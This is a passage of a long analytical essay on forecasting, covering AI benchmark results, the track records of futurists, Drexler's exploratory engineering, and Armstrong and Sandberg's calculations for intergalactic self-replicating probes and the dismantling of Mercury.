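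The ARC Prize Foundation's test ARC-AGI-3 puts a player into small computer games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.50 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. Only the standard harness allows a fair comparison between models, but the gap between Astra's two scores shows that a low score can reflect the software around a model as well as the model.

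Few people had quantified their doubts about these tests, so a better check on expectations is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It rewarded 169 participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about long-term risks. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, 80 were experts in the relevant subjects and 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been equally accurate overall.

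Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models scored significantly higher than the forecasters expected on three tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). According to Longterm Wiki, the superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July 2025, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores.

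An event with a probability of 2.3 per cent happens about once in 43 tries, so one such surprise could be bad luck. Four errors in the same direction make luck a less likely explanation, but the errors are not independent, since the same general improvement in language models raised all the scores. The tournament is good evidence that skilled forecasters missed that improvement, but weaker evidence that they will always underestimate AI.

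### Machines that arrived late

Other forecasters expected far too much. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He had good reason to be impressed by AI, because he and Allen Newell had built programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles. He believed these programs worked much as human thought does. But in 1985 no machine could do the work of a cook, a nurse or a plumber. Simon and Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. Lighthill was partly reacting to promises like these.

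Self-driving cars are a more recent example. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none did. In April 2019 he predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat of each car. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, had by then shown that driverless taxis were possible. It opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and by the spring of 2025 was giving about 250,000 paid rides a week in a handful of cities.

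Part of the delay comes from the difficulty of proving that a machine is safe. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they kill no more people than human drivers do. If the chance of a fatal crash is $p$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below $p$, a tester needs enough miles to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

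$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years. More cars would shorten the test, and simulation can find many faults earlier, but a faster computer in each car would not shorten the test.

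Robots that handle objects have also progressed more slowly than AI that works on a screen. In late 2025, a few months after the Olympiad results, Stanford researchers ran a contest in which AI systems controlled a simulated robot through 50 household tasks. The winning entry scored about 26 per cent, even with credit for partly completed tasks. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match one-year-olds at seeing and moving. A likely reason for the present gap is that language models learn from a vast amount of text, whereas nobody has a comparable record of what hands do and feel. A robot that learns by practising on real objects also cannot speed up the practice, and it can break the objects. Still, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to over 60 per cent in six months, so a contest result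 from 2025 is weak evidence of a lasting limit.

Gains on benchmarks do not show that an AI can build hardware, and a forecast about probes depends on whether it can. A program can check the answer to a FrontierMath problem in moments, and losing a game in ARC-AGI-3 wastes no material. Making a probe requires refining metals, manufacturing chips, assembling the parts and finding out why early versions fail. An AI that is good at mathematics might greatly speed up the design work, and it could direct human workers and existing machines instead of using robots. The time saved would depend on how much of the work is design and how much is waiting for furnaces, experiments and tests.

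### Whole lists of forecasts

Sceptics and enthusiasts can both find famous forecasts that support their views. Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, complained in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that most arguments about long-range forecasting consist of such anecdotes. A fairer test is to take a whole list of old predictions and score every one.

The best-known list of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. It named 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to grade the forecasts on a five-point scale. About 45 per cent had an average grade of at least "Okay", the second-best, which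 he counted as accurate. The experts gave their best grades to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasting and lasers, and their worst to human hibernation, excavation with nuclear explosives and cheap defence against ballistic missiles.

Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. They said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the forecasts. This doesn't establish how likely they thought each innovation was, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, found a clue in the book's next table. It lists 25 "less likely" innovations on which Kahn and Wiener would bet at even money, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent, so the 100 likelier innovations should have had probabilities above 83 per cent, nearly twice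 their actual success rate.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, got a much better result. They collected 81 predictions about land warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions within their expertise on a scale from 0 to 1. A prediction was correct if, anywhere in the world, the predicted system had passed its tests as a complete prototype, was on sale or was in at least experimental use. The average score was 0.76.

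Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well people predict the future when they are neither professional forecasters nor famous for being right. In 2022 he had Arb Research, a small consultancy, search the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, for predictions about technology at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives hit rates of 44 per cent for Asimov, 47 per cent for Clarke and 32 per cent for Heinlein. In 1950 Clarke correctly predicted that uncrewed craft carrying television equipment would make the first surveys of the planets from orbit. He also expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by 1983, but only two American landers had worked there by then. Heinlein did worst on hard questions, with one success in 17.

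The software engineer Dan Luu reached a more pessimistic conclusion in the same year. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored the predictions that were specific enough to judge. Patrick Dixon got 10 per cent right, Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent and Michio Kaku 3 per cent. For comparison, he scored some people not on the list, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right. Luu concluded that good forecasters know their subject in detail and study their own mistakes, but he acknowledged that picking these better forecasters from memory could bias the comparison.

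### Why the hit rates disagree

| Study | Forecasts | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | about 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | 76% (average score) |
| Karnofsky, with Arb Research | Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, 30 or more years ahead | 44%, 47% and 32% |
| Luu | Dixon, Kurzweil and Kaku | 10%, 7% and 3% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each scorer counted as right. Kott and Perconti compare their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which found that only 14 per cent of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead were successful. Fye's team allowed an event to miss the predicted year by up to 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that year, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2020 had to happen between 2011 and 2029. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020, so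 a weapon that was ready in 2005 would be a success by their rule but a failure by Fye's. Kott and Perconti's own figure also rises to 81 per cent if half-right forecasts count in full, and to 89 per cent if a forecast only had to point towards a promising line of research.

Kurzweil and his admirers often say that he got 86 per cent of 147 predictions right. Luu checked the list behind that claim and judged 7 per cent correct. He read each prediction as written and gave no credit for outcomes that were only vaguely similar.

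Luu also accused Karnofsky of rounding up. Karnofsky's percentages leave out predictions that Arb Research classed as ambiguous or near misses, and Luu thinks near misses should count as misses. For the three writers together, Arb counted 171 correct predictions, 218 incorrect ones and 69 that were ambiguous or near misses. Leaving out those 69 gives a success rate of 44 per cent, and counting them all as wrong gives 37 per cent. The difference is modest, so this objection explains little of the gap between Luu's futurists and Karnofsky's writers. Luu's complaint about what Arb accepted as a prediction matters more. Some of the predictions marked correct said only that something "may well" happen, and one was a string of questions about computers in professional sport.

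They also disagree about a set of 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, which volunteers had rated from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Karnofsky reported that 52 per cent were flatly false, based on pooling all the ratings. Luu objected that the volunteers had chosen which predictions to rate, so pooling gives extra weight to those that many people rated. When he averaged the ratings for each prediction instead, only three of the 105 rounded to "true". But averaging pushes scores towards the middle, and a single dissenter can move a prediction out of the "true" class. Averaging also reduced the number of flatly false predictions to 32, or about 30 per cent, though the record looks poor by either method.

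Even if everyone agreed on how to score forecasts, a hit rate would mean little without some measure of difficulty. Anyone can be right most of the time by predicting what is nearly certain. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets. According to Luu, he did this mostly by taking the safe side against people with unrealistic opinions. Muehlhauser found that old forecasting exercises almost never include a baseline, such as a poll of educated people or a simple extrapolation of the trend. Many forecasts are also too vague to check. A 1972 prediction that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 can be compared with a measurement, but there is no way to check a 1964 prediction that automation would by then have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", because nobody said what such a machine would have to do.

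Karnofsky and Luu also draw different lessons from low scores. Karnofsky thinks that if people can get 40 to 50 per cent of interesting long-range predictions right, such predictions deserve attention, even if the forecasters were badly overconfident. He expects careful modern work on AI, with stated probabilities and counterarguments, to do better. Luu replies that probabilities help only if they come from a good understanding of the data, and that much of this work extrapolates trends just as the futurists did. His example is Kurzweil's forecasts about computers, which projected ever faster growth from the shape of a curve when chip engineers already expected some of the causes of that growth to run out.

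### Too early or too late

Most of these lists are of things someone expected to exist by a certain date. Such a forecast fails if the thing is late, so a low hit rate usually means the forecasters expected too much too soon. The lists are much less useful for detecting the opposite error, because nobody can score an invention that no forecaster mentioned. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study. Their scoring rule also hides some underestimates, since a system that arrived ten years early still counts as a success.

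The economist John Kay (1998), discussing the Hudson Institute's work in *The future is not what it used to be*, observed that someone who projected the trends of 1966 in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living would have expected far more change than came. They would have expected too little only in electronics. Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007), in *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, found mixed results in half a century of American forecasts. Systems for integrating factory operations fell short of expectations in the 1980s, while firms adopted the internet in the 1990s much faster than forecasters had expected. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko agrees in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that most technology forecasts are too optimistic, but he names computers and wireless telephones as exceptions.

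Forecasters have also been more accurate about information technology than about physical machines. In Albright's study, about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with 50 per cent or less in each of the other eight fields, which included aerospace, materials and transport. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for sensing, communication, command and electronic warfare, and 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. A difference that large would be unlikely by chance, but it may partly reflect which predictions their five sources chose to make.

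Albright attributes the difference to sustained trends. In 1967 computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper, and each fall in cost let more people experiment with them and improve them. If he is right, a physical technology with steadily falling costs might be just as predictable. The tournament results on AI are a reason not to rely too much on this explanation. Language models were improving quickly in 2022, yet the participants failed to predict how far they would get in three years.

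An AI probe would combine computing with rockets, power supplies and factories, so a forecaster could easily underestimate its computer and overestimate everything else. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared American predictions from that period with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions of no change did neither significantly better nor significantly worse than predictions of change. Technical expertise in general helped only a little, and expertise in the particular subject did not help. This last finding conflicts with Luu's view that good forecasters share a knowledge of their subject, but his few hand-picked examples are not enough to overturn Wise's result.

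## Designing from known physics instead of current engineering

Exploratory engineering means designing a machine that nobody can yet build and working out from known physics whether it would run. It doesn't predict a year, which most of the old forecasts did, often wrongly. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the method in the 1980s, chiefly for machines assembled molecule by molecule, and Armstrong and Sandberg relied on it for their 30-gram replicator. It is meant to correct the habit, shared by many forecasters of probes, of assuming that industrial-era technologies will continue to dominate. Drexler said this unspoken assumption underlies expectations for this century.

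### A lower bound without a date

In his book *Radical Abundance*, Drexler reduced the method to three rules, which Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes* reprints. The designer should study kinds of system that current tools cannot build, ask only questions that current science can answer, and think like an engineer. The designer therefore relies on established physics and the known properties of materials, and ignores whether anyone has the tools to build the system. Thinking like an engineer mostly means leaving generous safety margins. An engineer who suspects that a model is wrong by 10 per cent for unknown reasons can add a 50 per cent margin and move on.

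Drexler contrasts designs with laws of physics. A law covers every possible system, so one counterexample refutes it, whereas a designer only has to show that some system can do the job, which one sound example proves. A sound design sets a lower bound on what future engineers will be able to achieve, because they could use it or a better one. Since the design need not be the best, the designer can choose parts whose behavior is easy to calculate. An article in Nanowerk (2013) similarly says that designers of molecular machines who aren't limited to structures chemists can make today can choose ones that present-day models handle with confidence.

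Drexler uses Tsiolkovsky as his model for designing from known physics. According to a review on the website Fourmilab, Tsiolkovsky had shown from basic principles by 1903 that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit and that known materials would suffice, although he had no idea how to build the engines, tanks or guidance. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), Drexler adds that engineers of the early twentieth century could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures well before anyone could make them. The first satellite was launched 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's work, in 1957, on a rocket that burnt kerosene. His lower bound on what rockets could do was sound, but his calculation did not indicate the date or the fuel.

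The method cannot supply dates because it studies what physical law permits, which does not change with time. Drexler calls this subject "the timeless implications of known physical law", and according to Oxford Martin School's *The next technological revolution*, he starts from the premise that the potential of technology has been the same throughout history. If molecular factories are possible now, they were equally possible in ancient Rome. Estimating when people will have them requires a development path and some idea of how fast people will follow it. According to its contents list, Drexler's 1992 technical book *Nanosystems* covers the path in a separate chapter, which works backwards from factories that build diamond-like materials, through simpler machines that operate in liquid, to things chemists might assemble first.

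The economist Robin Hanson admires *Nanosystems*, but in *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias he argues that Drexler later expected such factories to arrive suddenly without giving any reason. Hanson notes that the physics is equally consistent with technology growing at its present rate for a few more centuries or ten times more slowly for millennia. He guessed that people had covered 10 to 30 per cent of the distance in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, which left one to three centuries. (At a constant rate, those figures give 63 to 243 more years.) A reader replied that this was fair if human minds did all the work, but that capable machine intelligence would make it reasonable to expect faster progress.

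### Thirty grams, and the fuel to stop them

Because physics permits far more than anyone will build, Armstrong and Sandberg narrowed the possibilities by assuming that people will eventually copy whatever nature does and that they will automate any task. The first assumption let them treat self-copying machines and AI as plausibly available within a few millennia. They also allowed for these to be reprogrammed cells or modified animal brains instead of robots.

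Armstrong and Sandberg then set bounds on the replicator's mass, with Freitas's 500-tonne design as the upper bound. The lower bound was a molecular assembler of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$ kilograms, which Freitas and Ralph Merkle sketched in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledged that there is no known engineering path to it. The two bounds differ by a factor of about $10^{23}$, so physics and existing designs hardly narrow the estimate, and they used living things to narrow it further. The smallest seed weighs a millionth of a gram, but they allowed their machine thirty times the mass of the smallest acorn. Memory would take up little of this. They estimate that 100 terabytes could hold the connections of a human brain, and storing that much data at the density of DNA would take about a microgram.

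An acorn shows that a gram of matter can direct the building of a large structure, but it does so in soil, air and water, at a comfortable temperature, soon after leaving the tree. The replicator would have to start on a bare asteroid after millions of years in space. Armstrong and Sandberg answer that roots can extract minerals from many surroundings, that centipedes can walk over rough ground, and that the machine would also have lasers and a detailed knowledge of chemistry. But no organism combines these abilities in a vacuum. The figure of 30 grams therefore rests on an analogy, which is much bolder than the calculations that follow from it. It does not meet Drexler's standard for a lower bound, because there is no design behind it to check.

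The braking rocket accounts for nearly all the mass of each probe. If a fraction $\eta$ of the rocket's mass turns into energy, the best exhaust speed, as a fraction $u$ of the speed of light, and the mass ratio are

$$u = \sqrt{2\eta - \eta^2}, \qquad \frac{m_0}{m_1} = \exp\left(\frac{\operatorname{artanh}(\Delta v/c)}{u}\right)$$

For fission, Armstrong and Sandberg assumed a rocket could use 90 per cent of the energy in uranium, and deducted 5 per cent of the rocket's mass for structure. This gives $u = 0.0397$. Stopping from half the speed of light requires a mass ratio of about a million, so a 30-gram replicator needs a 31-tonne probe.

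| Braking rocket | Speed | Mass turned into energy | Probe's mass for a 30-gram replicator | Time to power all launches, 30 grams | Time to power all launches, 500 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 0.079% | 31 tonnes | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 0.36% | 13.6 tonnes | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 17.6% | 3.2 kg | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The last two columns show how long a launcher using the Sun's entire output would need to send probes to every galaxy within reach at that speed. In the fusion case, about 1.5 billion probes would go to 760 million galaxies, two to each. Armstrong and Sandberg rounded the masses up for this step. They also assumed that collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable power and that the launcher wastes half of that power.

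### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg would capture the Sun's output with a swarm of mirrors made from the planet Mercury. The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface, which would receive nine gigawatts of sunlight and deliver three gigawatts of power. A tenth of that power would launch material off the planet. Each kilogram takes nine megajoules to launch, so about 33 kilograms would leave every second. They allow five years for turning rock into working collectors, and in that time about five million tonnes would be launched. If half of it becomes mirrors weighing 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the mirrors would cover nearly 700 times the area of the original panels.

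Each round multiplies the area by a similar factor, so about six rounds are enough to enclose the Sun. In their simulation, the job takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the planet is removed in the last four years. They remark that the details hardly matter once such a feedback loop works, and the arithmetic largely supports this. If every round produced only a tenth as much, the job would take about three more rounds, or 15 more years.

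But the loop also produces heat, which Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable leaves out. Lifting all of Mercury against its own gravity takes $1.8 \times 10^{30}$ joules. If most of that work is done in four years, it requires nearly 200 megawatts for every square metre of the planet's surface, about three times what a square metre of the Sun radiates. If the machinery wasted even a tenth of that as heat, the surface would have to glow at about 4,300 kelvin to radiate it away, which is hot enough to boil iron. In their energy budget, nine times as much energy goes into processing and losses as into lifting, though builders could do some of the processing in space. They mention cooling only as a worry about the planet's core.

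If the surface had to stay below 1,000 kelvin, the job would take more than a thousand years with the smaller amount of waste heat and about 120,000 years with the larger, unless the builders spread radiators over an area much larger than the planet. The 31-year estimate is therefore too low, even though each step in it looks permissible on its own.

The launch would still be possible, because it doesn't require mining all of Mercury. A swarm that caught one ten-thousandth of the Sun's light could collect enough energy for the fusion launches in about seven years instead of six hours. A surface at 1,000 kelvin could radiate away the heat from mining Mercury for this smaller swarm in about 20 years, even with the larger share of waste.

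### Changing the other assumptions

Replacing the 30-gram replicator with the 500-tonne one multiplies every mass and energy by nearly 17 million. In the fusion case, the time required rises from six hours to 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the age of the galaxy. As far as energy goes, the main conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the analogy with acorns.

Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that Mercury contains about $3 \times 10^{15}$ kilograms of uranium, easily enough for 230 million fission probes of 31 tonnes. With 500-tonne replicators, the same number of probes would need more than 30,000 times as much uranium as the planet has. The table's figure of 938 years therefore accounts only for energy, since Mercury could fuel just several thousand of these larger probes.

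The rocket's efficiency matters even more, because it enters the exponent of the rocket equation. Halving the energy a fission rocket gets from its fuel reduces the exhaust speed by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ and raises the launch mass from 31 tonnes to about 9,600. The launches would then take nearly six days of the Sun's output instead of half an hour. That is still feasible, but the fleet would use about two thirds of the uranium in Mercury, including the common isotope that reactors would first have to convert into usable fuel.

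The two changes together are far more damaging than either alone. In *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, an interview with Muehlhauser, Sandberg said that with the small replicator it was practically irrelevant whether the launches took six hours or 15 years. But with a 500-tonne replicator and a fusion reactor 45 per cent less efficient, he put the time at a billion years. That figure roughly fits a rocket whose exhaust is 45 per cent slower. If the reactor instead released 45 per cent less energy, the paper's formula would give about a million years. The two readings differ by a factor of about a thousand, and the method gives little warning of this. A million years is still short on a galactic timescale, but in a billion years the expansion of the universe would carry many of the target galaxies out of reach.

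Armstrong and Sandberg themselves named rocket efficiency and dust as the most vulnerable parts of the design. At 0.99c, a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram strikes with the energy of a grenade. Their probes carry no shield, so they relied on numbers. If $\rho$ is the density of dangerous specks, $A$ the probe's cross-section and $d$ the distance, one probe can be expected to arrive out of every

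$$R = e^{dA\rho}$$

For the farthest galaxies, Sandberg and Armstrong calculated 31 probes per galaxy and rounded up to 40. If the dust were ten times as dense, each galaxy would require 31 to the tenth power, or roughly 800 trillion. Dust is a much smaller risk for probes sent to nearby targets. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that probes could still cross our local supercluster of galaxies if the dust were 36 times as dense as they had assumed. This agrees with the formula, and it suggests that he and Armstrong were too pessimistic when they wrote in the paper that a tenfold error would make it problematic to leave even the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies around the Milky Way.

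The assumed cross-section is more doubtful than the assumptions about dust. They set it at one square centimetre while the probe coasts, with the probe unfolding before it brakes. That is conceivable for a 5-kilogram antimatter probe, but a 15-tonne fusion probe as dense as water would have to be 150 kilometres long. If it were shorter, with a cross-section of 100 square centimetres, then under the same model trillions of probes would be needed for each of the farthest galaxies. Sandberg acknowledged in the interview that a very long probe would start to be hit from the side and that shielding is necessary inside a galaxy. He thought a good enough shield was possible if builders could make atomically precise structures, based on an informal, unpublished analysis by him and his colleagues. The heavier probes therefore seem to depend on Drexler's kind of manufacturing after all.

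### The ship that gathers its fuel

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted conservative assumptions, so they left out some devices that would have helped their case. One was the interstellar ramjet, which Bussard proposed in 1960. It would use an enormous scoop to collect the thin gas between the stars, which is mostly hydrogen, then fuse the hydrogen and expel the products behind it.

The basic physics looked excellent. Let the scoop have area $A$, the gas density $\rho$, and let fusion turn a fraction $\varepsilon$, about 0.7 per cent, of the gas into energy. A perfect ramjet moving well above a tenth of the speed of light then feels a thrust of

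$$F = \varepsilon\,\rho\,c^2 A$$

at any speed, and never runs out of fuel. With one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre, a 1,000-tonne ship accelerating at 1 g needs a scoop about 3,400 kilometres across. No solid funnel could be that large and light, but a magnetic field might guide the gas if the ship first stripped the atoms of their electrons.

Later work found problems with almost every part of Bussard's design. Ordinary hydrogen fuses so slowly that a proton in the Sun's core typically lasts billions of years before fusing. In 1975 Daniel Whitmire suggested using carbon as a catalyst to speed up the reaction, as happens in hot stars. In 1978 T. A. Heppenheimer calculated that compressing the hydrogen for the original reaction would radiate away about a billion times more power than the fusion produced.

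Drag is a further problem. If the ship brings the gas to rest on board before burning it, the gas pushes back with a force $\rho A v^2$, while the exhaust leaves at no more than $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,c$. The two forces balance at

$$v = \sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,c \approx 0.12c$$

and the ship can go no faster. To beat this limit, the reactor has to fuse the gas as it streams through at nearly full speed, or recover almost all the energy of stopping it.

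The magnets turned out to be as difficult a problem as the reactor. John Ford Fishback showed in 1969 that the strength of the material holding the magnets together limits how fast the ship can go. In 2022 Peter Schattschneider and Albert Jackson returned to Fishback's work and calculated the paths of particles through the ship's magnetic field. They found that a magnetic scoop can work in principle, but that for a thrust of ten million newtons, about what Bussard's ship needs, the field would have to be about 4,000 kilometres wide and 150 million kilometres long, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. They doubted that even a civilisation able to use all of its star's energy could build one.

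None of this rules out every conceivable ramjet. But anyone in 1960 who treated the thrust formula as a lower bound on what future ships could do would have been badly wrong, because Bussard had worked out the energy balance without designing the scoop or the reactor. Drexler's second rule excludes such a design, since nobody could yet answer the questions about those parts. A design can set a lower bound only if it is detailed enough for someone to find any part that would fail.

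The work on drag led Dana Andrews and Robert Zubrin to propose braking a probe with a loop of superconducting wire, whose magnetic field deflects the charged gas. According to Sandberg, their result implies that a probe could slow from 0.99c to ordinary interplanetary speeds in about two centuries. Such a magnetic sail would eliminate most of the fuel in Armstrong and Sandberg's probes, as well as the exponential relationship that makes the designs so sensitive to rocket efficiency. The probe would still need a power source that works after millions of years, and nobody has flown a magnetic sail.

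### The dispute over molecular assemblers

Drexler's work on molecular machines is the most thorough exercise in exploratory engineering, and the most disputed. In *Molecular engineering* (1981), he argued that once chemists learned to design proteins, they could use them to build machines that position reactive molecules with atomic precision. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described a general-purpose version, the assembler, which could also copy itself. *Nanosystems* then analysed gears, bearings, computers and whole factories made of stiff, diamond-like material, with chapters on friction, heat, radiation damage and positioning errors from thermal vibration.

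The best-known attack came from Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University. In October 2000 he said that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong, but eleven months later he declared self-replicating mechanical nanobots "simply not possible in our world". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes both statements.

Smalley raised two objections to assemblers in *Scientific American*. In a chemical reaction, the atoms around the site all influence one another, so an assembler would need a separate finger to control each of them, and there is no room for so many. He called this the problem of fat fingers. The fingers would also be sticky, since an atom that binds to one may not come off. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers.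 He wrote that enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's machines for making proteins) build complex molecules without them, and that an assembler would likewise bring whole reactive molecules together so that they react through ordinary chemistry.

Smalley then asked what kind of chemistry the assembler would use. Enzymes work in water, and he doubted that anything working in water could make steel, silicon crystals or the other materials Drexler wanted. If the assembler worked without water, he asked what would replace the enzyme, because pushing two molecules together does not by itself make them react in the desired way. Drexler answered that mechanical positioning would select the reaction, but the two never compared particular reactions.

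Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was refuting a machine that isn't in *Nanosystems*. The ribosome also shows that machines can build with molecular precision. The physicist Richard Jones, a persistent critic of Drexler, grants this in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*. But the ribosome is soft, wet and driven by random thermal motion, so it proves little about stiff, dry machinery made of diamond. In 2005 Jones listed the problems that he thought advocates had yet to solve, including whether the surfaces of tiny diamond parts would keep their designed shape, how much friction the moving parts would have, and how to get raw materials into a perfectly clean interior without letting anything else in.

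A 2006 US National Research Council review concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies that atomically precise manufacturing systems would eventually attain. Drexler (2013), in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, argued that computer models of stiff structures show that factory-style production is feasible. Designing from known physics calls for this kind of evidence, but the models are only as reliable as the chemistry built into them, and a factory needs billions of operations to go right.

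Experiments have achieved small parts of building things atom by atom. In 2003 a group at Osaka University used the tip of a microscope to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back, by mechanical contact alone. From 2008 Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham had public funding to test some of the reactions that Freitas and Merkle had worked out for building diamond. The group used force to flip silicon atoms between two positions, but it did not build diamond. Protein design, the route that Drexler described in 1981, has advanced much further. Biochemists now design new proteins by computer, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

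Drexler correctly identified a field decades early, but the machines he analysed in most detail remain unbuilt. Unlike with the ramjet, nobody has found a calculation that shows they would not work. Nick Szabo argues in *Theoretical Applied Science* that people who hoped to have diamond assemblers in the near future distracted attention from the real value of Drexler's work. That is a fair defence of the method, but it is little help to a forecaster who needs to know whether a probe's builders will have assemblers.

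### From "not forbidden" to "reachable"

The general objection to arguments like Armstrong and Sandberg's is that the laws of physics forbid very little. They allow a ramjet with a magnetic field as long as the Earth's distance from the Sun, and even all the air in a room gathering in one corner. Building a machine that physics permits also requires tools, materials, tests and reasons to pay for it all. Hanson advised against confusing "a clear vision with a short distance".

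Armstrong and Sandberg reply that although their plan is a series of designs that must all work, most of them have substitutes. If dust proves too dangerous, builders could add shields instead of sending more probes. A magnetic sail could also replace the rocket. The plan does need one substitute, because its fusion reaction, as written, combines deuterium with tritium. Half of any stock of tritium decays in about twelve years, so none would be left after a flight between galaxies. Helium-3 can replace the tritium. It is stable, and its reaction with deuterium releases slightly more energy per kilogram of fuel, although it is harder to ignite.

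The value of such substitutes is easy to calculate in a simple case. If a plan has $n$ necessary steps, and each step has $k$ independent routes that work with probability $p$, the whole plan works with probability

$$P = \left[1 - (1-p)^k\right]^n$$

If a plan has five steps, and each depends on a single technical route with a 50 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has a 3 per cent chance of success. With three independent routes for each step, the chance rises to 51 per cent. Armstrong and Sandberg are therefore right that a plan can be more reliable than any one of the routes it uses.

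The formula holds only if the routes fail independently, and many of the plan's routes would not. Sandberg's dust shield, his most heat-resistant laser sails and the efficient optics he proposed for slowing a probe with light all rely on atomically precise manufacturing, so a failure in that field would rule out all three. The plan depends even more on self-replication, which is used to produce the mirrors at Mercury. The replicator must do the same work at the destination, without help and using whatever rock it lands on. The plan includes several ways to stop a probe but no substitute for a machine that can reproduce its own factory.

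## The mass and power of a probe's computer

Armstrong and Sandberg allowed about a microgram for the memory of their 30-gram replicator. In Hein's 2016 estimate, the computer and the equipment to power and cool it make up 240 of the probe's 260 tonnes. Each step of his calculation is simple, so readers can easily change an input and recompute the total.

### From a brain's computing power to 260 tonnes

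Hein took the computing power of a human brain to be $10^{20}$ floating-point operations per second, meaning additions, multiplications and the like. To find how much hardware this requires, he started from the Spanish supercomputer MareNostrum, which managed $2.5 \times 10^{10}$ operations per second for each kilogram. He assumed that this figure would improve by a factor of 100,000 by 2050, which means doubling about every two years from the time he wrote. The mass of the computer is then

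$$\frac{10^{20}}{2.5 \times 10^{15}} = 40{,}000\ \text{kg}$$

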